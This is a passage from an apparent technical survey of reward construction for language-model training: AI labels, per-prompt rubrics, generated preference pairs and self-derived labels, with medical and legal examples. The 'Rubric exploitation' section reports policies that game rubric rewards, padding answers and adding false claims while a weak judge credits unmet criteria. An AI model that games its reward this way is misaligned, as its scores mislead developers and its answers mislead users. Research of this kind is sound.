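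On prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, evaluators rated 88% of the RLAIF model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the RLHF model and 64% for the starting model. Lee and colleagues estimated that model labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining both kinds of label did no better than using human labels alone.

Direct scoring, in the last row, needs no preference pairs or reward model. During training, a small judge model rated each answer from 1 to 10, and the score was the average of those ratings weighted by their probabilities:

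score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

A judge that is equally likely to give 7 or 8 produces a score of 7.5. Using a judge avoids one cause of over-optimisation, because there is no reward model whose training data goes out of date as the policy changes. In the conversation test, the judge and the untrained policy were the same model. Self-rewarding models take this arrangement further.

These results are good evidence that model labels can replace human ones for summaries and everyday conversation. They are weaker evidence for a domain without curated data, because Lee and colleagues chose the labelling instructions for each task by checking which produced labels closest to the human ones. A developer with no human labels cannot choose instructions this way. The method also did not work on SHP, the dataset of Reddit votes, where neither human nor model labels led to a meaningful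 improvement after the researchers corrected for length.

Training on model labels can also make a policy more appealing and less accurate. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 at Tencent to label answers to Chinese and English prompts, then had people check about 500 pairs in each main category. The labels were right 78% of the time on open questions, but only 56% on mathematics and 48% on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-3.5 tended to label detailed, attractively written answers as better even when they were wrong.

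The policy trained on these labels won more human comparisons than it had before, but the share of its answers that people found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points. The researchers then gave GPT-3.5 the standard answers so that it could separate correct responses from incorrect ones before comparing them. Label accuracy rose to 80% on mathematics and 82% on multiple-choice questions, and the policy trained on the new labels had a satisfaction rate 2.08 points higher than before training. The test had only 240 prompts, so the first policy gave about 11 fewer satisfactory answers and the second about 5 more. The gain in label accuracy is much clearer, but it required someone to provide the standard answers.

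Those answers may still be worth paying for. GPT-3.5 labelled all nine responses to a prompt for ¥0.32, while paying three people to compare a single pair cost ¥6.3, about 20 times as much.

### A rubric for each prompt

A general principle cannot include the facts that matter in a particular case. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a fixed list of generic criteria, such as whether a response is concise and contains correct information, worked less well than criteria written for each prompt. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that, for any fixed list of criteria, there is some standard of quality that the resulting scores fail to predict at all. The proof doesn't show that anyone holds such a standard, which weakens it as an objection to fixed lists.

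Gunjal and colleagues built rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. The method has five steps:

1. **Reference answer.** The source dataset supplies an answer to the question, which stands in for an expert's judgement.
2. **Criteria.** A language model reads the question and the reference answer and writes a list of criteria, 7.5 on average.
3. **Weights.** The model marks each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers gave these categories weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.
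4. **Grading.** The policy writes 16 answers to the question, and a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, decides which criteria each answer meets.
5. **Reward.** The decisions become one score per answer, and training makes answers with above-average scores more likely.

The score is a normalised weighted sum:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

w is the weight of a criterion, and c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so rewards are comparable between questions with long and short rubrics. A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion that a program can check.

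One of the medical questions concerns a man of 65 kg whose blood is dangerously acidic. How much sodium bicarbonate should he receive in the first four hours? A standard formula gives 780 mEq (a unit of dose), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. A simplified rubric with weights of 5, 3 and 1 might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
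| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommends about 150 mEq at first, not the full amount | 5 | No | Yes |
| Shows how the formula gives 780 mEq | 3 | Yes | No |
| Explains that the test results indicate severe acidosis | 1 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 4/9 = 0.44 | 5/9 = 0.56 |

Answer A omits only the essential safety advice and receives 44% of the reward, even though a reader who followed it could give five times the recommended dose. If the other answers to this question average a reward of 0.3, training will make answers like A more likely. The real rubric for this question has seven criteria, and with the weights from step 3, an answer recommending the full 780 mEq could receive about half the reward.

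Giving the safety advice a weight of 20 would lower A's reward to 4/24, or 0.17, and a veto would lower it to zero. Some of the methods in Chen and colleagues' survey include vetoes, but the developer has to know in advance which omissions are serious enough for one.

### Results in medicine and science

The researchers tested the medical policy on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. They tested the science policy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. In relative terms, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond than training on a judge's plain ratings from 1 to 10.

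The best method showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall rating instead of using the weighted sum. A weighted sum is easier to inspect, since a developer can see which criteria an answer failed, but Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights could be brittle.

In a further experiment, they trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

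| Basis of the training reward | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. Much of the benefit therefore came from having a good answer. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat the reference answer alone, but the difference in their results is 0.3 points.

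GPT-4o-mini graded the training answers and the HealthBench test answers, so some of the gain may come from the trained model learning to give answers that GPT-4o-mini grades highly. GPQA-Diamond largely avoids this problem because it has an answer key, but the gain there was smaller.

### Who writes the criteria

A preference label applies to one pair of answers, while a rubric can be used to grade all 16 answers in a training step and any that the policy writes later. In a rare medical specialty, writing rubrics could be a much better use of a few doctors' time than labeling pairs. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench, and other groups have built similar benchmarks for law, finance and consulting. Scale AI, the company behind *Rubrics as Rewards*, supplies training data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in both criteria and labels.

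Evidence is mixed on whether experts write better criteria than models. In the HealthBench experiment, physicians' rubrics did about as well as those a model wrote from reference answers. But Chen and colleagues report that on RubricBench, a set of 1,147 deliberately hard comparisons, replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved judges' accuracy by 27% on average. The model-written rubrics mostly covered features such as format and length and left out unstated requirements such as safety limits. In another study they describe, carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy to 42.9%, from 55.6% without a rubric.

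These findings are compatible if the reference answers already contained the expertise that a model would otherwise miss. Writing criteria may also be easier for HealthBench prompts than for RubricBench's hard cases.

Even a good rubric may not suit the task. In a study of legal work that Chen and colleagues cite, rubric scores correlated at only 0.150 with the true ranking of the answers, compared with 0.908 for direct comparisons between answers. A lawyer may recognise the better of two arguments without being able to list what makes it better.

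A reference answer is useful only if it contains the information the criteria need. In one of the published science examples, the question is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers" (probably a garbled form of "emulsifiers") affect solubility. The one-sentence reference answer says only that ethanol dissolves it better. A model wrote seven criteria from this answer, and six of them cover material that isn't in it. One criterion gives four points for explaining how immulcifiers work. A policy would earn those points by treating the word as a real term, and might lose them by questioning it.

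**The model's own pooled answers** can replace the reference answer. In *Compute as Teacher*, Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026) had a policy write eight answers to each question, then had a frozen copy of the original model combine them into one, in the hope that one answer would get right what another got wrong. The frozen copy then wrote at least five yes-or-no criteria based on the combined answer, and GPT-4o checked each of the eight answers against them. The reward was the share of criteria an answer met. For a question about mild high blood pressure, an answer would score 4/5 if it suggested lifestyle changes, recommended seeing a doctor and met two other criteria, but wrongly gave a definite diagnosis.

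The researchers tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. HealthBench scores rose by up to 30% over those of the original models. The models' own rubrics produced better policies than asking GPT-4o directly whether an answer matched the combined one. For two of the three models, these rubrics did about as well as physicians' rubrics.

This is encouraging for domains where nobody has written reference answers. The process still relies on people and outside models, since the training questions came from HealthBench and GPT-4o graded the answers in both training and testing. The combined answer also depends on the policy's existing knowledge. If all eight answers omit a dangerous drug interaction, the combined answer and the criteria will probably omit it too. In mathematics, combining eight wrong answers produced a correct one on only about 1% of all questions. Progress also slowed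 as the policy's answers became more alike, because there were fewer differences left to combine.

Preference pairs can teach a model to write rubrics. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Rubric-ARM, a system in which one model writes a rubric for a prompt and another, the judge, uses it to choose between two answers. Both models earn a reward of 1 if the choice matches the label in a preference dataset and 0 if it doesn't, and the judge earns a small extra reward for following the required format. The researchers train the judge while the rubric writer stays fixed, then swap. Training both at once would be unstable because each model's reward would depend on another model that kept changing.

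Rubric-ARM scored 4.7% higher on average than earlier methods on tests of reward models. However, training it requires labelled pairs, which a domain without curated data lacks. Its initial training used existing collections, including UltraFeedback and Skywork, and its later training used only general subjects. Like a reward model, a rubric writer can learn to favour length, because it is rewarded for criteria such as "gives more detail" whenever the longer answers in the training pairs are the preferred ones.

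### Rubric exploitation

A policy can learn to score well on the criteria without giving better answers, a problem that *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls rubric exploitation. This can happen because the judge marks criteria as met when they aren't, or because the rubric omits something important.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, another study from Scale AI, measured these two causes separately. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then checked the judges' decisions but had no influence on training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly credited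 and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three checking models reject / weight of all new credits

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the checking models, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the checking models, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21% throughout |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28% throughout |

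With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, most of the apparent progress late in training was false. The medical policy's HealthBench scores peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini kept giving higher rewards. The earlier paper *Rubrics as Rewards* used the same judge, which is a reason for caution about its HealthBench results.

Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes. They gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some parts (36% of errors), inferred something the answer did not state (35%), or accepted a related point in place of the exact one (29%). In the bicarbonate example, a judge might credit an answer that names the formula but never applies it.

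Even with a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, training produced a medical policy whose answers beat the original model's only when graded with the rubric. The three checking models chose the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the original model's on 78.4% of prompts without it. They rated the trained policy's answers about one point higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.91 points lower for conciseness.

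In the training rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a warning to see a doctor. Another 8.6% was on criteria that require the judge to check whether something is true or absent. The imbalance is probably because it's easier to list what an answer should contain than everything that could be wrong with it. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria of the second kind that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also grew longer and included more false claims.

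These results are somewhat uncertain. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each policy only once, and their analysis doesn't prove that the rubric's balance caused the decline. The checking models are not human experts, although they agreed with expert graders about as well as the experts agreed with each other. HealthBench may not settle the question either, because 76.1% of the weight in its physician-written rubrics is also on "contains" criteria, so a policy could raise its score partly by saying more.

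The researchers also looked for a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely the policy would have been to write the same answers without it:

gap = average of [ log π(y | prompt) − log π(y | prompt and rubric) ]

Here y is an answer written with the rubric in view, and the average is per token (a word or part of a word). A gap near zero means the policy already writes much as it would with the rubric in view. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap stopped improving at about the time the checking models' scores peaked, so a developer could have used it to decide when to stop training. It wouldn't have revealed the flaws in the rubric, though. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the gap kept improving to the end, even though the checking models, grading without a rubric, rated the final answers below the original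 model's.

### Coverage without factual support

Wang, Yang and colleagues (*From Refuse to Richness*, 2026) tested what happens when a rubric covers only what an answer should mention. They wrote rubrics listing the required and optional points for 4,000 prompts and trained the same models with different rewards. Required points earned up to 0.8, and optional points counted only if an answer covered every required one. An answer with three of four required points would score 0.6, however many optional points it included.

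The researchers also checked whether every factual sentence was supported by a document supplied with the prompt or by reliable general knowledge. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters.

| Training reward | Answers with no unsupported claim | Coverage score | Factual claims per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
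| Rubric only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Support, rubric and preference | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

Training on the rubric alone raised coverage but cut the share of fully supported answers by more than half. The policy learned to include less in its answers when trained on support alone, because leaving out a required point carried no penalty. A second model, with 8 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off.

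The fall in support looks worse than it is, because one unsupported claim fails a whole answer. If each of the original model's claims had the same independent chance of being supported, that chance would be roughly 91%. At that rate, only about 3% of answers with 36 claims would be fully supported, compared with 9.7% of the rubric-only policy's answers. The policy's individual claims may therefore have been no less reliable than the original model's, but its answers contained many more of them. A patient who acts on the one false claim in a long answer would still be worse off.

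The last row of the table combines the different goals:

reward = 0.5 × support + 0.4 × coverage + 0.1 × preference

Support is scored 1 or 0, and preference is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model. An answer with an unsupported claim can still earn credit for coverage. Wang and colleagues found that stricter versions, which gave no credit for coverage if any claim lacked support, made models worse at other tasks such as creative writing. The rubric-only version of Qwen3-4B was the best at creative writing, winning 37.6% of comparisons against a fixed opponent, compared with 20.8% for the original model and 29.2% for the combined reward. The right balance therefore depends on the domain, as a medical adviser needs the check on facts much more than a novelist does.

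Other researchers have tried to make the criteria harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the policy cannot rely on a fixed template, such as starting every answer with a bulleted summary to satisfy a criterion about organisation. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses programs to check criteria wherever possible and shows the judge model only the information needed to assess the rest. Neither method can penalise an error that the rubric doesn't cover.

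Models are not yet good at predicting those errors. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the model-written pitfalls from their medical rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that writing useful pitfalls requires human intuition and knowledge of the field. A specialist may therefore contribute more by listing the mistakes models make than everything a good answer should mention.

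## Preference pairs whose order is known from how they were made

Making sure that one answer is worse than another takes much less expertise than writing down everything that makes an answer good. Anthropic's Wikipedia pairs relied on this, because restored text is almost certainly better than vandalised text. Developers can also create such pairs deliberately by producing one response under better conditions than the other, for example with a stronger model, and labelling it as preferred without asking a judge.

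Some of these labels will be wrong, because a strong model sometimes gives a worse answer than a weak one. Random mistakes partly average out over many pairs, as they do with human annotators. The greater risk is that better conditions change something like length or tone instead of improving what the developer cares about.

For example, a man in England who worked with asbestos in 1985 learned last month that he has mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, and asks whether he can still sue his former employer. He usually has three years from the date when he knew, or should have known, that he was seriously ill and that his work was to blame. A tempting wrong answer is six years, the limit for most contract claims, and a client who relied on it could lose the right to sue.

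### Where the prompts come from

All these methods start from a list of prompts, which a domain without preference data often lacks too. For Self-Instruct (2022), people wrote 175 example tasks, GPT-3 generated about 52,000 more, and a filter removed near-duplicates. Magpie (2024) used no examples. It gave a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model continued the text with a plausible request. TaP (2025) starts from a taxonomy, a tree of subjects and their subdivisions, and generates prompts for each branch in any chosen language. TaP reports that models trained on the resulting data did better than models trained on an open dataset 180 times larger.

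Each approach can miss what people ask. Self-Instruct tends to stay close to its original tasks, so it is unlikely to produce many legal questions if the original list has none. Magpie reproduces the requests that were common in the chat model's training, which probably included few about industrial disease. A taxonomy can include a branch for time limits on injury claims, but the man with mesothelioma may not know that his question involves a time limit. He might write that his old job has made him ill and ask what he can do, without mentioning a date. A prompt generated from that branch would probably contain all the facts a lawyer needs, so a model trained on such prompts gets no practice in asking for missing ones.

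### Opposite instructions to the same model

A developer can ask one model the same question twice, with an instruction to answer well and an instruction to answer badly. An early version of this method, RLCD, trained a reward model on the resulting pairs. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, added a check called the self-rewarding score. Their method, DLMA, assumes that a better answer is one that the good instruction makes more likely and the bad instruction makes less likely:

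R = log( π(a₁|good, q) / π(a₁|bad, q) ) − log( π(a₂|good, q) / π(a₂|bad, q) )

Here q is the question, a₁ is the answer written under the good instruction, and a₂ is the one written under the bad instruction. Suppose the log-probability of a₁ is −60 under the good instruction and −75 under the bad one, a difference of 15. The values for a₂ are −80 and −70, a difference of −10. The score is 15 − (−10) = 25, which supports the original label. A negative score would suggest that the bad instruction had produced the better answer.

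DLMA then trains the model with a version of DPO that subtracts 0.2 times the pair's score, R, from the gap between the two answers before calculating the loss. The answers in a pair with a score of 25 therefore have to end up further apart than those in a pair with a score of 5. DLMA caps scores at 40 and −40 so that no single pair dominates.

The score works only on text the model wrote itself. Liu and colleagues compared it with human labels on PKU-SafeRLHF, first on the answers already in the dataset and then on new answers produced with opposite instructions.

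| Source of the label | Agreement with people, dataset's answers | Agreement with people, new answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B, asked which answer is better | 52.2% | 56.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, self-rewarding score | 51.0% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4, asked which answer is better | 85.2% | 87.4% |

They suggest that two answers from the same model differ mainly in what the instructions changed, while answers from different sources also differ in many other ways. A developer therefore can't use the score to label existing answers from lawyers or other models.

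With GPT-4 as the judge, the 7-billion-parameter DLMA model won 55% of comparisons with the original model on safety prompts and lost 8%. It won 45% and lost 34% against a model trained by DPO on the dataset's human labels, and won 40% and lost 38% against one trained by RLHF on the same labels. The RLHF result is too close to count as a win.

These tests concerned harmlessness and helpfulness, which even a small model can vary on request, but a model can be legally accurate on request only if it already knows the law. Suppose it has mistakenly learned that the limit in the asbestos question is six years. It gives six years when asked for an accurate answer, and when asked for an inaccurate one it changes the number and happens to write three, which is correct. The wrong answer is then labelled as the better one. The self-rewarding score would probably agree with the label, because the model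 is more likely to write "six years" when told to be accurate.

### A demonstration against the model's own answer

Many organisations have good answers but no comparisons between them. *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) gives the examples of prescriptions in health records and conversations with expert customer support staff. A law firm's letters of advice would be another example. Such records can stay inside the organisation, which helps when outside annotators aren't allowed to see them.

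A developer can turn each letter into a preference pair by asking the model the same question and labelling its answer as worse. SPIN (2024) trains the policy directly on these pairs with a method like DPO, then repeats the process with new answers from the improved policy. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a separate reward model to score the demonstrations above the policy's answers, uses reinforcement learning to train the policy on those scores, and then repeats both steps. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour.

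Two rounds of their method on UltraChat, a collection of conversations, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the conversation test MT-Bench from 5.37 to 6.60 out of 10. SPIN reached 6.16 after one round but fell to 3.29 after the second. The reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench also rose, from 55.9% to 69.8%. But its accuracy on safety fell from 62.2% to 48.9%, about chance level, perhaps because helpful conversations contain few examples of a good refusal.

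The paper's title describes alignment "Without Explicit Human Preferences", but human preferences sometimes influenced the demonstrations. For a test on summaries, Zeng and colleagues took 10,000 demonstrations from a model already trained on human comparisons with RLHF. UltraChat's conversations came from ChatGPT, which was also trained with RLHF. The results therefore don't show how well the method works with a firm's own letters.

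The method assumes that the demonstration is always better than the model's answer. A letter that predates a change in the law breaks this assumption, and so does a policy that has overtaken the person who wrote the demonstrations. There is also a less obvious problem, which follows from a formula that Sun and van der Schaar discuss. If a classifier learns perfectly to tell demonstrations from the policy's answers, the reward it provides is

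reward = log( probability that the demonstrator writes y / probability that the policy writes y )

This measures how typical an answer is of the demonstrator, not how good it is. A solicitor's reply to the man with mesothelioma would give the three-year limit, but would also open with "Dear Mr Hughes", cite the Limitation Act 1980 and end with the firm's fees. A reward model could recognise the letter by any of these features, and the policy could then get a high reward by adding a greeting to its six-year answer. Sun and van der Schaar also warn that simple reward modelling on such pairs can lead to reward hacking.

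Repeating the process helps to some extent. Once the policy also writes "Dear Mr Hughes", the greeting no longer distinguishes its answers from the solicitor's, and the reward model has to rely on the remaining differences. The time limit might be one of the last differences the model learns, since it is a single word in a long letter.

### A stronger model against a weaker one

The easiest way to get a better and a worse answer is to give the same prompt to two models of different sizes. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that training on such pairs can improve a model even when neither answer is better than what that model already writes. They call the difference in quality between the two answers the delta.

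Geng and colleagues started from the supervised 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 and kept almost all the prompts from its preference data. The original recipe used answers from much larger models and about $10,000 worth of ratings from GPT-4o. They instead paired answers from one small model, labelled as preferred, with answers from an even smaller model of the same family. The table shows average scores on 11 standard tests.

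| Training data for DPO | Score of the preferred model | Score of the rejected model | Tülu's score after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 preference data | | | 63.0 |

Answers from the best pair of small models worked as well as the original data. The first row of Qwen results is in some ways more surprising, because Tülu improved by about 2 points after training on answers from a model that scored 11 points below it.

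A model with a low average score can still be strong in some areas. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1% on a test of competition mathematics, twice Tülu's 31.2%, so its answers there were not weak. More than a third of the total gain came from AlpacaEval 2, in which a model judges answers to general prompts. Scores on two tests of factual knowledge, which is closer to what a legal adviser needs, rose by only 2 to 3 points.

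Several controls show that the order of the answers matters. In the simplest control, the researchers counted the bold section headings in Llama 3.2 3B's answers and trained the model on answers with only two or three.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Preferring 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Preferring 3 headings to another answer with 3 | 6.1 |
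| Preferring 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |

Imitation trained the model to write three headings, but the preference for three over two taught it that more headings were better, without setting a limit. After training, it turned almost every word into a heading.

The effect was smaller for general quality. Llama 3.1 8B's score across eight tests rose from 63.9 to 64.3 when it learned to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model. Training it on the reversed pairs instead lowered the score to 63.2, and training it to imitate its own answers lowered the score to 62.7.

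A larger model isn't always a better source of preferred answers. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu on answers from each of the 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen models. Results generally improved as the quality gap within a pairing grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. But pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B one made Tülu worse. Training on these pairs made both answers less likely. The researchers suspect that this discouraged good behaviour, since even the rejected answers were much better than Tülu's own.

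Ranking responses by model size can also favor the worse response. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to trick into answering harmful requests than the 1.5B model, and training on pairs of their responses cut Tülu's average resistance to such tricks from 90.1% to 74.7%. The original Tülu 3 data also lowered it, to 79.1%, so the prompts are probably part of the cause. The 11 general tests did not reveal the problem.

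### Why two mediocre answers can teach something

Geng and colleagues explain the result with a simple mathematical model. Each classifier is a list of numbers, or a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to the true direction. A student that is right 80% of the time is 36° from the truth. Two teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time are 54° and 72° away. Imitating the better teacher pulls the student towards a worse direction. Training on preferences instead moves the student along the difference between the teachers:

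change in student ∝ better teacher − worse teacher

Each teacher's component along the true direction is the cosine of its angle, so the difference between them has a component of 0.588 − 0.309 = 0.279. Because this is positive, the step moves partly in the true direction, even though both teachers are worse than the student.

The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors, which harm the student only if they strengthen errors it already makes. Two random errors rarely point in the same direction in a space with many dimensions. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly chosen teacher pairs with these accuracies would improve the student. Training for too long still harms the student because the teachers' errors build up.

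The assumption of random errors is doubtful for language models, which learn from much of the same text and probably share many mistakes. In the mathematical model, an example on which both teachers give the same label has no effect. Similarly, if Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B both answer that the man with mesothelioma has six years, their pair contains no information about the correct limit. But the answers still differ in other ways. Geng and colleagues read some of their pairs and found that the larger model often gave more detail or explained its reasoning. The rejected answers were longer on average, possibly because the smaller models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Tülu could therefore learn from the mesothelioma pair to explain the six-year limit clearly and stop without repeating itself.

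### What reasoning pairs teach

In a follow-up, *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at the bank Capital One tested the idea on step-by-step reasoning, where a program can check the final answer. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematics problems. In one version, the preferred solutions came from the 7-billion-parameter s1 model and the rejected ones from the 3-billion-parameter s1 model, with no check on either. In another, both solutions came from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, and the preferred one had the correct answer. Both versions improved Nemotron's mathematics by similar amounts, although training it to imitate the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions made it worse.

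The researchers then replaced the preferred solutions with ones from more capable models, with up to 49 billion parameters. Mathematics scores barely changed, but scores in science and programming, which the training did not include, rose steadily. The researchers think Nemotron was already too good at mathematics to improve much.

Their most surprising test used pairs in which both solutions came from one smaller Nemotron model, with all four combinations of correct and incorrect final answers on the same 3,500 problems. The base model scored about 71.1% in mathematics, and every combination raised this to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones worked best, but even the reverse helped somewhat.

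Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learns mainly from the quality of the reasoning, not from whether the final answer is right. Their experiment doesn't fully support this. When both solutions are correct, or both incorrect, the way the pairs were made doesn't establish which is better reasoned, yet training on these pairs helped too. Some of the gain probably comes from training on this kind of text, regardless of which solution is marked as preferred, and a control with randomly ordered pairs would have measured how much. The differences are also small enough that repeated training runs might change the ranking.

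Selecting pairs provides better evidence for the quality of reasoning. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, rated each solution on five qualities, including whether each step followed from the one before. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in one of these qualities worked about as well as training on all 16,500. However, this selection requires a judge, which the method of constructing pairs was supposed to replace. The result would also worry a lawyer, because an argument for the six-year limit can be coherent even if it starts from the wrong statute.

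### New pairs inside the model

LENS (2025) makes new pairs by altering the embeddings of existing ones. Embeddings are the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent each response. A small network learns to compress and reconstruct these lists, and slight random changes to the compressed versions produce new pairs that keep the original labels. In the reported experiments, this was 18 times faster than generating new text.

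LENS can only expand an existing set of labelled pairs, though that set can be small. It also assumes that slightly changing the embeddings doesn't reverse the order of the answers, which may not hold in law. The sentences "you have three years" and "you have six years" are nearly identical, so their embeddings are probably close together, and a random change could move the embedding of the correct answer towards the wrong one. The new pair has no text, so nobody could notice the error by reading it.

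### When polish predicts the label better than the law

In all these constructions, the preferred answer can differ from the rejected one in several ways at once, and a reward model gives most weight to whichever difference predicts the label best. Suppose a lawyer examines 100 pairs of answers about time limits from a large and a small model. In every pair, one answer is polished and the other clumsy, and one is legally right and the other wrong. The large model's answer is the polished one in 90 pairs but the correct one in only 55. If polish and correctness are unrelated, the pairs divide as follows:

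| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Pairs out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polished and right | Clumsy and wrong | 49.5 |
| Polished and wrong | Clumsy and right | 40.5 |
| Clumsy and right | Polished and wrong | 5.5 |
| Clumsy and wrong | Polished and right | 4.5 |

When a polished wrong answer is paired with a clumsy correct one, the wrong answer is labelled as better in 40.5 of 46 cases. A reward model that fits this data will therefore predict with 88% confidence that the polished wrong answer is better. Although the labels in this example are right more often than not overall, a million more pairs would only increase the model's confidence in the same mistake.

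Developers can reduce the problem by making the two answers as similar as possible. Geng and colleagues suggest, as future work, introducing specific errors into existing answers or having people lightly edit the answers of weak models. A program could change "three years" to "six years" in a solicitor's correct answer. The two versions would then have the same length, tone and fluency, so the reward model would have to learn from the difference in legal content.

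Invented errors may be easier to spot than the ones models make. A model might, for example, start the three years at the diagnosis when a doctor had already told the man the likely cause a year earlier. Light editing avoids this problem because the error comes from the model. A solicitor corrects only the date, and the corrected version becomes the preferred answer. Each pair takes a few minutes of a specialist's time, and the method works only if the solicitor notices the mistake.

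## Labels drawn from a model's own judgements

A solicitor can correct a wrong time limit only if they know the right one. On some questions nobody knows the answer, or people do little better than guessing, so paying for more labels mostly adds more mistakes. Proofs that would take a specialist months to check are already an example, and there will be others if models take on work that people can't evaluate.

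Several methods take the labels from the model itself. They assume that pretraining has already given the model concepts such as truth and helpfulness, so the developer only has to elicit them.

### Two early attempts

In the conversation test of RLAIF, a copy of the untrained policy graded the policy's answers. In 2024, researchers at Meta introduced self-rewarding language models, which turned this into a loop. The model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them itself, and trains with DPO on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. The improved model then writes and scores the next batch. People supply some examples at the start, but nobody corrects the scores afterwards, so a model that overrates long answers can come to prefer them more strongly with each round.

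Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues published in 2022, doesn't ask the model for a verdict. It reads the model's internal activations after a claim followed by "Yes" and after the same claim followed by "No". A small classifier, called a probe, turns each set of activations into a probability. The probe has no labels to learn from, and its training only pushes the two probabilities to add up to one and to be far apart:

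loss = (p_yes + p_no − 1)² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

Probabilities of 0.9 for a claim and 0.1 for its opposite give a loss of 0.01, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25. Swapping the first two probabilities also gives 0.01, so the loss doesn't show which end of the scale means "true". The probe may also have learned something other than truth, because any feature that separates a claim from its opposite can give a low loss. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that CCS could instead learn whether a claim agreed with a character mentioned in the prompt.

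### Weak teachers and easy questions

Two alternatives keep some human labels. Weak-to-strong generalisation, which researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2023, accepts that the labels are poor and hopes that a capable model will learn the task from them without copying all the mistakes. In experiments, a small model plays the part of the unreliable human. It learns from correct labels and then labels new data for a larger model. The usual measure is

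performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the larger model when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

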